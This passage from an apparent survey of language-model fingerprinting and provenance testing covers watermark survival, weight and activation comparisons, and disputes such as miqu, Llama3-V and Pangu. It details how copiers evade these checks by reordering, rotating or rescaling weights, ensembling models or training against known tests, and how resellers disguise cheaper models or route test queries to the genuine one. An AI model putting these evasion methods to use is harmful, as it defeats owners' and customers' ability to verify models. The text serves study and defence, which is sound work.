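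An owner whose fingerprint fails a check may still have evidence for their claim. For the topic watermark, 35 percent of the questions still gave a p-value below 0.01, compared with the 1 percent expected by chance. An owner who asked 100 questions would have overwhelming evidence, provided that the host didn't recognize the topic and block it. An unrelated model is also very unlikely to correctly name the hero of a made-up novel, so even one surviving EditMF pair would be strong evidence against the host. The eight schemes that failed completely leave the owner with no such evidence. The test covered only chatbots without tools or long reasoning, all of them small by current standards.

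### Why fainter marks do not help

An owner might train the model less strongly on the pairs, so that it does not give the replies with suspiciously high confidence. Nasery and colleagues reject this because fine-tuning erases weakly learned pairs first. The Perinucleus experiments show a trade-off between preserving the pairs and preserving the model's performance. With 1,024 pairs and no safeguards, 97 percent of the pairs survived fine-tuning, and the model scored 58.0 on a set of benchmarks. Safeguards that kept the model closer to the original during training raised the score to 61.1 but cut survival to 77 percent. For natural questions with random replies, the same safeguards cut survival from 40 to 9 percent.

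FPEdit partly solves this problem. It edits the reply into a small part of the weights and gives it a lower probability, so the host had to give up about a tenth of the model's usefulness to make 90 percent of the checks fail. That is the largest loss in the table, though many hosts would accept it.

Two other schemes do not rely on a fixed reply. KinGuard trains the model on more than 300 short texts about two invented families, and the owner later checks whether a suspect model can continue them. After fine-tuning, KinGuard scored between 62 and 100 percent, while Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash mostly scored zero. But KinGuard's score is an AUROC, for which guessing gives 50 percent and an unmarked model scored 55, so a score of 62 barely distinguishes a marked model from an unmarked one. The tests covered fine-tuning, merging, damaged questions and a search for fixed replies,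 but not a host who knows how KinGuard works.

EverTracer trains the model on ordinary news articles and checks whether the suspect model assigns them higher probabilities than slightly reworded versions. The questions look natural, and there is no secret reply to block. But the owner needs the model's probabilities as well as its words, and a host can stop supplying the probabilities.

### A host with several models

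Nasery and colleagues assumed that the host has no other model of equal quality. Fu and colleagues tested a host who runs three models of similar size together. Each model may carry its own planted pairs, unknown to the host. Only one of the three has memorized any given secret reply, so the other two outvote it.

They tried this on Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash and ImF. When the models combined their choices token by token, every check failed in every combination. When each model wrote a full reply and the three then chose the least surprising one, 98 percent of checks failed for Instructional Fingerprinting, 100 percent for Chain & Hash and 78 percent for ImF, whose replies are closer to what the other models would say. The combinations did about as well as the main model alone, or better, on six benchmarks.

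The assumption is therefore poor for models of seven or eight billion weights, since anyone can download several of comparable quality. Some of these combinations used helpers newer than the model they protected, such as Llama 2, and a host with better helpers has little reason to use a stolen model at all. Someone with a leaked model far better than anything public is in a different position, because much weaker helpers might make its replies worse. Fu and colleagues did not test such a combination. Running three models also roughly triples the computation needed for every reply, although the host can stop running the helpers as soon as the owner stops looking.

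### Newer schemes and the attacks they faced

Nasery and colleagues recommended that questions look like ordinary ones, that replies not stand out in the model's probabilities, that owners stop relying on exact replies, and that learning one secret not reveal the others. Designers have followed this advice unevenly. *Construction-Driven Injection*, from July 2026, plants questions that mix two languages the way real speakers do, which makes them harder to filter. But the owner still checks whether the reply begins with a fixed text, which is the strictest form of exact matching and the easiest to defeat.

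*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) includes an adaptive test in which half of the owner's questions leak and the host trains a small add-on on them to remove the planted behavior. The training eventually erased that behavior on all the leaked questions. The behavior on the other questions held up better when the owner had spread the signal over more questions, and a version with eight parts did better than one with four. The result supports the advice to keep secrets independent, but it may not carry over to a host who instead blocks replies the model is too sure of.

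*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) puts the mark in the structure of a reply's meaning instead of its words. The model learns to organize its answers on one topic in patterns that the owner can look for in replies to natural questions. The scheme allows for a host who reworks replies before sending them, which can defeat exact matching. However, all the marked replies share these patterns, and Nasery and colleagues were able to learn the topic watermark because its marked replies had traits in common.

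The most demanding test comes from *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), in which the attacker knew the entire method and trained the model to evade it using substitute test inputs. Similarity to the original fell almost to −1, the lowest possible value, on those inputs, but it stayed above the threshold of 0.5 on the owner's private inputs, and stronger attacks mainly damaged the model. This is good evidence that private inputs can protect a scheme whose method is public. But the scheme's designers ran the attack themselves, and the method seems to require access to the model's internal computations, which a host who sells only replies would not give.

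### Impostors and false claims

A company might advertise an expensive model, secretly serve a cheap one, and try to disguise the switch. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, developed GhostPrint, which fine-tunes a weak model to answer an examiner's questions as a stronger one would. They report that it consistently got past representative tests at a low training cost, while the weak model remained useful.

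Their theory explains this for a single layer of the network. Let *R* be the difference between the strong model's weights and the weak model's in that layer, and let *r* be the rank of the add-on that the host trains, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which it can change the output. The examiner's questions also vary in different directions, by amounts λ₁, λ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. With the best add-on, the average squared error of the imitation is at most

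‖*R*‖² × (λ<sub>*r*+1</sub> + λ<sub>*r*+2</sub> + …)

If the questions vary in only *r* directions, the sum is zero and the imitation can be perfect on them. A few standard questions such as "Which model are you?" come close to this case. The researchers also proved that a small add-on cannot imitate a sufficiently richer layer on all possible inputs, so varied questions make the deception harder. A thief might use similar tuning to make a stolen model resemble one of the control models in a provenance test, which would raise the score the true parent must exceed.

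The opposite fraud is claiming someone else's model. In *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), the owner reads a coded message from the model's replies, and a secret key determines which replies count as 1 and which as 0. As with Uchida's watermark, a claimant who chooses the key afterwards can read any message from any model. Error correction does not help, because the forged message contains no errors. The remedy is a commitment like the one Adi and colleagues used, with a timestamp added.

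Optimized questions are more exposed to such claims. Chen and colleagues point out that nothing ties the questions to whoever trained the model, so anyone who can use the model can search for their own set. According to Xu and colleagues, the FIT-Print method addresses this problem by optimizing the questions toward a specific signature. An owner who registers the questions before releasing the weights also has an earlier date than any thief could have.

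*iSeal* (2025) plants its mark using a separate network that only the owner has, and lets a judge assign the questions. In all four models tested, the original mark remained detectable after five more marks with different keys were added. A thief who adds a mark therefore has a copy with both marks, while the owner can produce an original with only the owner's mark.

### Replies that change with the conversation

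Most of these tests put each question in a new conversation. Customers talk to a model for longer, and its style drifts. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined 700 conversations of 24 turns between two models. A classifier that tells the two apart reached an AUROC of 0.880 on the opening turns and 0.775 on passages that ran past the sixth turn. Combining its predictions on several later passages raised the AUROC to 0.818.

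Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found a more specific cause. A model that continues a conversation begun by another model imitates its style. A dishonest reseller can exploit this by letting the advertised model answer the first four turns and then switching to a cheaper one. Later turns cost more because the software resends the whole conversation with each new message, and the switch saved 52 to 61 percent of the cost of eight turns.

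Tian's classifier flagged 97 percent of replies by a DeepSeek model passed off as Claude Sonnet when that model handled the whole conversation, but only 72 percent after a switch partway through. For Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same developer, the rate fell from 87 to 54 percent. Training the classifier on examples of switched conversations helped mainly with the substitutes that appeared in those examples.

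Asking the model to flip a coin or name a random number avoids the imitation, and Tian detected every substitute this way. But long conversations change a genuine model's answers to these questions too. When Tian set the threshold using new conversations, the test wrongly flagged Claude Sonnet in 28 percent of long sessions and Gemma 27B in all of them. A reseller could also evade the test by sending its questions to the advertised model and everything else to the cheap one. A simple classifier recognized 98 percent of test questions of familiar kinds while flagging 1 percent of real users' requests.

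Tian's own test, LINEUP, compares the reseller's replies with the advertised model's replies in the same conversation. At each tested turn, the examiner sends the full history to the official service four times and ranks all five replies by how typical they are of the model. If the reseller is honest, all five come from the same source and each is equally likely to rank last. One turn is weak evidence because an honest reply ranks last a fifth of the time, but it would do so four turns in a row only once in 625 cases. Over four turns, LINEUP detected 81 percent of the substitutes and wrongly flagged 5.6 percent of honest sessions, at a cost of about $0.45 in calls to Claude Sonnet.

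LINEUP needs official replies from the same period and with the same settings as the reseller's, and the examiner needs access to the official service. It tests whether a service runs exactly the advertised model, which suits a paying customer. The owner of a stolen model cannot use it to prove that a thief's fine-tuned copy descends from the original, because the copy would stand out from the official replies just as an unrelated model does.

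## 2024 to 2026: comparing the weights of two models

An owner who can only query a suspected copy depends on replies that the host can filter or alter. An examiner who has the weights of both models can compare them without the host's cooperation, a planted mark or a secret question. Anyone can download the suspected copy's weights if its maker has published them. If the model runs on a private server, a court would probably have to order access.

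### How reordering spoils a direct comparison

The simplest method is to write all of each model's weights as one long list and calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists. The examiner multiplies the lists number by number, adds up the products and divides the total by the lengths of both lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Identical lists score 1, while unrelated lists of billions of numbers usually score close to 0 because positive and negative products cancel out.

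Zeng, Wang and colleagues studied this measure in *HuRef* (2023) and found that the direction of the list hardly changes once a model's initial training has settled. Chat assistants and Chinese-language models that other developers had made from Meta's first Llama model stayed very similar to it, while independently trained models scored almost zero. They also fine-tuned a copy with a penalty for resembling the original, and its performance dropped quickly as the similarity fell.

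But a copier can lower the score without any training by reordering the hidden units. The table shows a block with two hidden units, A and B, each with two incoming and two outgoing weights.

| | Original | After swapping A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights | A: 2, 1; B: −1, 2 | B: −1, 2; A: 2, 1 |
| Outgoing weights | A: −2, −1; B: 1, −3 | B: 1, −3; A: −2, −1 |
| Cosine similarity to the original | 1 | 0.08 |

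Both versions compute the same outputs. The disguise is like a student reordering independent statements, which changes the order of the tokens but not what the program does.

Thakur and Khoury measured the effect of reordering the hidden units in fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. In all four families, reordering cut the cosine similarity between each copy and its parent by more than 93 percent, to 0.07 or less. Two unrelated models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, scored 0.158, so a disguised copy can look less related to its parent than an independent model does.

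In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues found smaller drops from this reordering alone, to 0.37 for a Llama model and 0.59 for a Qwen model. They probably counted all the weights, including those that the reordering leaves in place. When they also reordered the attention layers and the numbers that pass between layers, the scores fell to 0.04 and 0.09.

Zeng and colleagues had foreseen this problem and proposed a normalization that multiplies weight matrices together so that any reordering in one matrix cancels the matching reordering in the next. The products also include the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. The result is a table with one row and one column per token, so an examiner can line up the tokens of two models.

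Publishing such a table would reveal details of a secret model. Zeng and colleagues therefore trained a network that turns the table into a picture of a dog, so that models with the same parent produce pictures of similar dogs. The developer publishes the picture with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the weights, that the developer computed the picture honestly. In a test with 72 people, 94.7 percent of the answers about these pictures were correct. The researchers acknowledge that the network sometimes produces similar dogs for different models.

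### A product that ignores the order

Thakur and Khoury's score also relies on multiplication, but it compares a model's blocks one by one. A language model is a stack of blocks. Each block takes a list of *d* numbers, the model's current representation of the text, computes a correction and adds it to the list. In Llama 2 7B, *d* is 4,096.

Let *W*<sub>in</sub> be the matrix of weights into a block's hidden units and *W*<sub>out</sub> the matrix of weights out of them. A copier who reorders the units multiplies *W*<sub>in</sub> by a reordering matrix *P* and *W*<sub>out</sub> by its reverse, *P*<sup>T</sup>. The two cancel in the product:

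(*W*<sub>out</sub>*P*<sup>T</sup>)(*P* *W*<sub>in</sub>) = *W*<sub>out</sub>*W*<sub>in</sub>

Each entry of the product is a sum with one term per hidden unit, so reordering the units doesn't change it. In the example with units A and B, the first entry is (−2 × 2) + (1 × −1) = −5 before the swap and (1 × −1) + (−2 × 2) = −5 after it. The whole product has the rows (−5, 0) and (1, −7) in both cases. A copier who doubles a unit's incoming weights and halves its outgoing ones also leaves the product unchanged. In a block with only these two matrices, the dummy neurons that made watermarks in image networks unreadable don't change the product either, because their terms add up to zero, although Thakur and Khoury did not test this.

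Even in independently trained models, the diagonal entries of these products, which link each number in the representation to itself, tend to be large and mostly negative. Thakur and Khoury suggest that this is because each block learns a correction to a representation that passes through unchanged. In their test, a network without this shortcut, trained to similar accuracy, did not develop the pattern.

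The sum of the diagonal is called the trace. A test that used only the trace did worse than guessing at recognizing relatives, with an AUROC of 0.417. Thakur and Khoury therefore remove that part, much as MOSS discards code that the teacher handed out. The full method is as follows:

1. For each block of both models, calculate the product *W*<sub>out</sub>*W*<sub>in</sub>. Llama's blocks contain a third matrix, which the score leaves out.
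2. Subtract the average of the diagonal from every entry on the diagonal. In the example, the average of −5 and −7 is −6, so the rows become (1, 0) and (1, −1).
3. Find the one-to-one pairing of the two models' blocks that gives the highest total cosine similarity between these remainders.
4. Average the similarities of the paired blocks.

On small language models, the subtraction cut the average similarity of independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015. Related models already scored far higher than independent ones without it, so in this test it widened the margin but did not change the ranking.

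Meta's chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 0.995 against its parent, while the more heavily trained Code Llama scored 0.336. Independent models scored at most 0.0004 and distilled students of small models 0.002. Reordering the hidden units of the four fine-tuned models changed their scores by less than one ten-millionth.

The score also reflects partial copying. The researchers copied between 0 and 16 blocks from one small network into an independent 16-block network, and the score rose almost in proportion to the number of copied blocks.

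Re-Basin instead searches for the reordering that best aligns two models, then compares them directly. It withstood the same disguises in Thakur and Khoury's tests but took 388 milliseconds per pair of small language models, compared with 5 milliseconds for the product.

### Training the signal away

A copier who knows how the score is calculated can train the copied model to lower it. Thakur and Khoury tried this on a small network with 24 blocks while limiting changes to its outputs. Lowering the score to 0.084, the level of an independently trained network, increased the network's error by 1.5 percent. Lowering it reliably below that level, to 0.054, increased the error by 12 percent. When they limited changes to the outputs more strictly, the score stayed above 0.9.

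Many copiers would accept a loss of 1.5 percent, but the figure for a large language model could be higher or lower. Independent versions of this small network resemble each other much more than independent large models do, so a copy of Llama 2 would have to lower its similarity to the original to about 0.0004, instead of 0.084, to look unrelated. However, a large model also has far more weights to adjust, which could reduce the loss. Thakur and Khoury warn that the result may not hold for other attacks or architectures.

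The score depends only on the two sets of weights, so a copier who holds the original can calculate it exactly and keep altering the copy until the score is low enough. Mossad, the program that disguises copied code, used MOSS's scores in the same way.

### Using reordering to calculate a p-value

Thakur and Khoury's method cannot give a p-value below 0.125 with only seven independent models for comparison, and training hundreds more at this size would be far too expensive. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by reordering hidden units to create comparison models.

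Tests that compare the weights of two models check whether the models started from independent random weights. If they did, unit 5 in one model has no special connection to unit 5 in the other, because ordinary training treats all units alike. Training was then just as likely to produce the first model with its units in any other order. The examiner can create 99 reordered versions of the first model with very little computation and check whether the original resembles the second model more than all of them do. For an independent pair, this happens only once in a hundred cases.

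A faster version needs no reordered copies. It pairs the hidden units of the two models one-to-one so that the paired units are as similar as possible overall, then checks how closely their positions in the layer agree. If the models are independent, the pairing is random, so ten units would all pair with the unit in the same position once in 3,628,800 cases. Real layers have thousands of units, and the examiner combines the results from all 32 layers of a model.

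Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. For all 69 related pairs, the p-value of the faster test was below 10<sup>−307</sup>, too small for the computer to represent. One of the derived models, Llemma, had received further training that amounted to more than a third of Llama 2's original training. The p-values of the 141 independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

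Comparing the models' outputs was less reliable than comparing their weights. Code Llama's next-token predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than the predictions of two independently trained models differed from each other. Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data with different random starting weights, and their tests did not flag them as related. They found that miqu, the internal Mistral model that leaked in 2024, was not independent of Llama 2 70B.

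These p-values are exact if the owner trained the original in the ordinary way, whatever the maker of the suspect model did. A dishonest maker therefore cannot cause a false alarm, but can easily cause a miss by reordering the copied units so that they no longer line up with their counterparts in the original. Normalizing first would not help, because a score that ignores the order of the units is the same for all 99 reordered versions.

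Zhu and colleagues built a second test for such copiers, but it lacks the exact guarantee. Each hidden unit in a Llama model computes two numbers, which the block then multiplies. The examiner runs the same texts through both models and pairs their units twice, once using each number. If the models are related and the first pairing matches unit 5 with unit 812, the second should too, because a copier has to move both numbers together to keep the model working. If the models are independent, the two pairings are unrelated.

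On the 141 independent pairs, this test's results were again spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values would be, though there is no proof that they are p-values. All the related pairs scored below 10<sup>−307</sup>.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced single blocks of a fine-tuned Llama 2 with new ones that they trained from scratch to imitate the old ones. The test still detected the connection for each of the 32 blocks, with values of 10<sup>−26</sup> or less. This makes the test harder to escape but its result harder to interpret, because a low value can come from a layer trained to imitate another as well as from copied weights. The researchers replaced the blocks one at a time, so it remains unclear what a copier could achieve by retraining all of them.

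### Rotation

Reordering is one of many changes that leave a model's outputs the same. A copier can also rotate the representation that passes between the blocks, which mixes all its numbers while preserving lengths and angles. The matrices in the product then no longer line up between the original and the copy. Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that this would destroy their signal. But they argue that it would also change what the model computes, because Llama and similar models multiply each number in the representation by its own learned scale, which ties the numbers to their positions.

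The argument doesn't hold for Llama models. A year and a half earlier, Zhu and colleagues had proved that a copier can absorb these scales into the neighboring weights and still rotate the representation without changing any output. They did this to Llama 2 7B and compared the result with the original using HuRef's three products. Ordinary fine-tuned versions scored at least 0.98, but the rotated copy scored 0.08 to 0.10, within the range of independently trained models (−0.01 to 0.13). Thakur and Khoury's score would very probably fail too, but nobody seems to have tested it.

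The examiner might try to undo the rotation by calculating the one that best aligns the two models. Zhu and colleagues tried this, but the calculation also aligned independent models, so it would have produced false positives. Their second test, which pairs the units twice, still gave values below 10<sup>−307</sup> for rotated copies because it is based on what the hidden units compute, which the rotation doesn't change.

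### Comparing what the models compute

Other methods also look at activations, the numbers a model computes inside its layers while it processes a text. A copier who wants to keep the model working has less freedom to change activations than weights. To measure activations, the examiner usually needs the suspect model's weights.

REEF, a method from 2025, runs the same 200 texts through both models and takes the activations at one layer. For each model, it builds a table of how similar the activations are for each pair of texts. It then compares the two tables with centered kernel alignment (CKA). Reordering or rotating the activations doesn't change the tables. REEF treats a score below 0.5 as a sign that the models are unrelated.

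Tang and colleagues found two problems with this. The first is that CKA can give unrelated data a high score. It gave 0.976 for two unrelated sets of random numbers, using 200 samples of 8,192 numbers each. Random lists of this length are almost perpendicular to one another, so each table contains little except the similarity of every sample to itself, and two such tables look alike. A corrected formula reduced the score to 0.001.

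The second problem remained after the correction. Tang and colleagues compared seven models, none derived from another, and every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, above REEF's cutoff. When they replaced the trained weights with random ones, the average score fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Training therefore adds to any similarity due to shared architecture, perhaps because the models learned from similar text.

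A higher cutoff would not fully solve this. Even with the corrected formula, Qwen3 1.7B was closer to the separately trained Qwen2.5 7B (0.685) than to its own chat version (0.674). Plagiarism detectors have the same difficulty with short assignments, where independent solutions resemble each other because everyone solves the same problem.

### Following the path through the layers

Tang and colleagues propose comparing how the activations change from layer to layer. Two models may reach similar representations by different routes. Their method, TrFP, records three numbers for each text at each layer:

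- the size of the layer's change relative to the representation it received
- the difference between this relative size and that of the previous layer
- the distance between the current representation and the one at the start

Suppose the representation starts with length 10, the first layer adds a change of length 2 in the same direction, and the second layer adds a change of length 3.6. The relative sizes of the changes are 0.2 and 0.3, a difference of 0.1. The total distance is 5.6 if the second change points the same way as the first, and 1.6 if it points the opposite way.

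All three numbers depend only on lengths, so reordering doesn't affect them. Rotation shouldn't either, but Tang and colleagues tested only reordering. The method then subtracts each layer's average over all 200 texts to remove what the texts have in common, much as Thakur and Khoury subtract the average of the diagonal. It then calculates the cosine similarity for each text and layer and averages the results. If the models have different numbers of layers, it compares layers at the same relative depth.

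The table shows Tang and colleagues' scores for models derived from Llama 2 7B. They used only the last two layers and 4,096 rare tokens for the HuRef column. The last two rows before the averages show smaller models, which their developers made by pruning Llama 2 and training it further. The bottom row gives the average for unrelated pairs in a separate test.

| Model | Further training, tokens | Cosine similarity | HuRef | REEF | TrFP |
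|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 370 million | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chinese Llama 2 7B | 13 billion | 0.93 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Code Llama 7B | 500 billion | 0.53 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llemma 7B | 700 billion | 0.51 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sheared Llama 2.7B | not stated | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Sheared Llama 1.3B | not stated | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Unrelated pairs, average | | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.25 |

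HuRef's products withstand reordering but lose nearly all the signal after long training, when the plain cosine similarity is still above 0.5. REEF withstands long training, but its scores for the two pruned models are lower than its average for unrelated pairs. Of the four, only TrFP separates every model in the table from the unrelated average by a wide margin.

In the separate test, Tang and colleagues used 56 models from seven families. With a cutoff of 0.5, TrFP correctly classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated ones. REEF classified every pair as related. Cosine similarity and HuRef classified every unrelated pair correctly but missed 6 to 8 percent of the related ones.

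The comparison favors TrFP by applying the same cutoff to every method. Unrelated pairs averaged 0.003 with HuRef, so a much lower cutoff would have caught more copies without obvious false alarms. Sağlam and Schmid criticized fixed thresholds in tests of plagiarism detectors for much the same reason. The 672 unrelated pairs also come from only seven families, which form 21 combinations, so the test is weaker evidence about the false positive rate than the number of pairs suggests.

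### Private inputs

The strongest evidence for TrFP is the adaptive test, in which the copier knows the method but not the owner's texts. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Falcon3 7B and Qwen3 1.7B to move away from the original's path through the layers while keeping their language ability. The copier measured progress on 200 questions about common misconceptions, and the owner used 200 texts from a collection of toxic and harmless statements about social groups.

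The similarity fell almost to −1 on the copier's questions but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's texts throughout 1,000 training steps. Doubling the strength of the attack on Falcon3 hardly lowered the similarity on the owner's texts but greatly reduced the model's performance.

When the texts are private, a copier can still run the public method but, without the feedback that Mossad relied on, can't check whether the disguise works on those texts. Thakur and Khoury's score doesn't involve a secret of this kind. The result also supports Nasery and colleagues' assumption that the owner's random choices are the only thing a copier doesn't have.

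Tang and colleagues tried only one kind of attack, in which the copier trained on a single narrow set of questions. Training on thousands of varied texts might produce a disguise that also works on the owner's private texts. Those texts may not stay private, either. If the owner has to reveal them in a dispute, later copiers can train against them, and the test would then fail almost completely, as it did on known questions. Adi and colleagues' secret pictures had the same weakness, but TrFP's texts are easy to replace because the method doesn't have to plant anything in the model. All five collections of texts that the researchers compared separated a Qwen model's chat version from unrelated models.

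### Models of different shapes

A copier can change a model's architecture as well as its weights, for example by removing layers. Thakur and Khoury's score requires both models to have the same number of blocks and the same representation size, so it cannot compare Llama 2 with a model that has half as many blocks. TrFP can handle some changes of this kind, as the results for the pruned models in the table above show.

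Zhu and colleagues' second test can also show where the parts of a model came from. Meta had announced that it made Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 blocks, by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32. The test matched all 28 blocks to their sources and showed that Meta had left out blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29. The researchers also compared Mistral 7B with StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which mixes layers of different types. In the first block, some of the attention weights were clearly related to Mistral's, while two of the three other matrices looked independent, a difference that an overall score would have obscured.

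Another group of methods uses singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. A matrix keeps its singular values when someone reorders or rotates its rows and columns. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) calculates the square root of the sum of squared singular values for each weight matrix. It follows this number from the first layer to the last, stretches the two models' curves to the same length and correlates them. For weights that average about zero, the number is a fixed multiple of their standard deviation, which an earlier method compared layer by layer.

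Chen and colleagues tested more than 110 pairs of models in three groups: independent models, different sizes from one developer's series (such as Qwen2.5 3B and 7B), and models with a shared parent. Their score was lowest for independent pairs, higher for pairs from the same series and highest for pairs with a shared parent. Earlier methods also gave high scores to pairs with a shared parent but had difficulty telling the other two groups apart.

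Models from the same series have similar curves even when they share no weights. This helps an examiner who wants to know which company probably built a model, but it complicates an accusation of copying. A developer who closely followed a competitor's published training recipe might also get a similar curve.

Rescaling a copied model's hidden units changes its singular values but not its outputs, so it is also an easy way to disguise the copy. In Thakur and Khoury's tests on small networks, a method that compared singular values separated related from unrelated models perfectly before rescaling. Afterwards, its AUROC fell from 1.0 to 0.0, which means every unrelated pair ranked above every copy. According to Chen and colleagues, two other methods, GhostSpec and SELF, use products of attention matrices instead of single matrices. In such products, rescaling inside the attention layer cancels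 out, as reordering does.

### Which model came first

Like Thakur and Khoury's score, the other comparisons do not show which of two models is the original. Zhu and colleagues' tests reject the claim that two models started independently, but they do so both for a parent and its descendant and for two descendants of the same parent. Zhu and colleagues left reconstructing a full family tree to future work. MoTHer recovers such trees, but Thakur and Khoury note that it needs a collection of related models, not a single pair.

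Release dates usually show which of two published models came first. They are less useful when a company accuses a rival of copying an unreleased model, because both companies may have to rely on their own internal records. An examiner who finds that two models are related should also check whether both derive from a public model. Zhu and colleagues' tests classify Vicuna 1.5 and Code Llama as related, although neither developer copied the other and both started from Llama 2, which Meta had published.

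## 2024 to 2026: public accusations and what the evidence showed

Researchers who test a weight comparison usually know beforehand which models are related, but in a public dispute often only the accused company knows, and it has a strong interest in the answer. Since 2024, accusers have used evidence such as leaked abilities, weight statistics and server records, but few have reached an answer that both sides accept.

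### Miqu and Llama3-V

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu without naming its maker. People who tried it noticed that its replies resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral sold only as an online service. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on social media that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. He suggested on the download page that the uploader credit Mistral, and the model stayed online.

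The uploader had done almost nothing to disguise the copy beyond renaming it, since quantization leaves the weights nearly unchanged. Mensch didn't explain what kind of watermark it carried or whether anyone had used it to find the employee, so the case doesn't show that watermarks work. It does provide modest evidence for weight comparison, because Zhu and colleagues' tests later linked miqu to Llama 2 70B, as expected if Mensch's account is correct.

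Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images, appeared at the end of May 2024. Its three developers advertised that it had cost less than $500 to train. A few days later, a GitHub user pointed out that Llama3-V's code was that of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 with some variables renamed, and that its weights ran in MiniCPM's software once the names matched. The user also reported that adding a little random noise to MiniCPM's weights gave a model that behaved much like Llama3-V.

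MiniCPM's developers, at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, then presented stronger evidence. They had trained their model to read characters on ancient bamboo slips, using scans that they had labelled themselves and never published. Llama3-V could also read the characters, and it made mostly the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because any two accurate models would agree on the correct ones. The ability to read the slips served as an unintended model fingerprint.

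The Llama3-V team first replied that it had only used MiniCPM's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Two of the three members later apologized and said that the third had written the code, and the team withdrew the model. Nasery and colleagues credit the outcome to fingerprinting through queries to the model, but the accusers also used the public code and weights. The disguise was about as weak as renaming variables in copied code, which plagiarism detectors have ignored since the 1970s.

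### Pangu and the spread of the weights

In mid-2025 Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, which it presented as its own work. Each block of this mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) accused Huawei of deriving the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B by upcycling, which means turning the ordinary blocks of a finished model into experts and then training further. They signed as the "Honest AGI Community" and gave one shared email address.

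Their method uses the standard deviation of the weights, which measures how widely they spread around their average. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the standard deviation of each of the four weight matrices in every attention layer. This gives four curves that run from the first layer to the last.
2. Shift and scale each curve so that it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Only its shape then counts.
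3. If one model has fewer layers, stretch its curves to the length of the other's.
4. Calculate the correlation between matching curves, where 1 means the same shape.

Reordering the hidden units disrupts a plain cosine comparison but doesn't affect this method, because it doesn't change the spread of a matrix. The method also needs no texts, no planted mark and very little computing.

The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5 14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also checked some models with a known parent. NVIDIA's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B and two fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B had nearly the same curves as their originals. The most relevant check was Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba had openly upcycled from its own Qwen 1.8B and whose curves remained similar to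 its parent's.

These checks show that copies tend to score high. An accusation also needs evidence that independent models seldom score high, and that evidence is much weaker. Critics objected that the same calculation can give high scores to models that nobody believes to be related. For example, suppose the standard deviations in four successive layers are 0.002, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.005 in one model and 0.010, 0.014, 0.015 and 0.021 in another. The correlation is 0.97 because both curves rise with depth, even though the second model's weights spread roughly four times as widely. Each curve has only one point per layer, and neighboring layers tend to have similar values, so there are few independent points to compare.

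In Yoon and colleagues' own figures, different models in the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9 against one another, so the top of that range is close to Pangu's 0.927. This fits Chen, Shang and Liu's later finding that a developer's models can have similar curves without sharing weights. Yoon and colleagues also compared the models' feed-forward layers and again found Pangu and Qwen2.5 14B very similar. Their baseline for unrelated models was a single pair.

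Yoon and colleagues also rely on documentation that they accuse Huawei of partly fabricating. They cite Huawei's report of training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens as proof that their method survives very long training. If the figure is false, it is not evidence that the method is robust. If it is true, Huawei would have used an enormous amount of computing to train a copy, when the usual reason for copying is to avoid most of that computing. Either way, the test cannot be validated on a pair of models whose relationship is still disputed and which the test itself is supposed to establish.

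Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation in July 2025. It said it had trained the model on Huawei's own Ascend chips without starting from another company's model, and had followed the license terms of the open-source code it used. No court or independent panel seems to have ruled on the dispute. Alibaba had published Qwen2.5 14B under a license that lets anyone build on it if they keep the copyright notices, so even if the accusers were right, Huawei's offense would be hiding the model's origin.

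Both companies had published their weights, so outsiders could have used stronger tests than a correlation of curves. *AWM* (2025), which compares weight matrices, separated all the related pairs from the unrelated ones in a set of 150 pairs, and it is meant to withstand upcycling, among other changes. The standard-deviation method is also easier for a copier to evade than these tests, because it assumes that nobody has rescaled the weights layer by layer. Such rescaling can change the shape of the curves without changing any output.

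### Traces of the starting values

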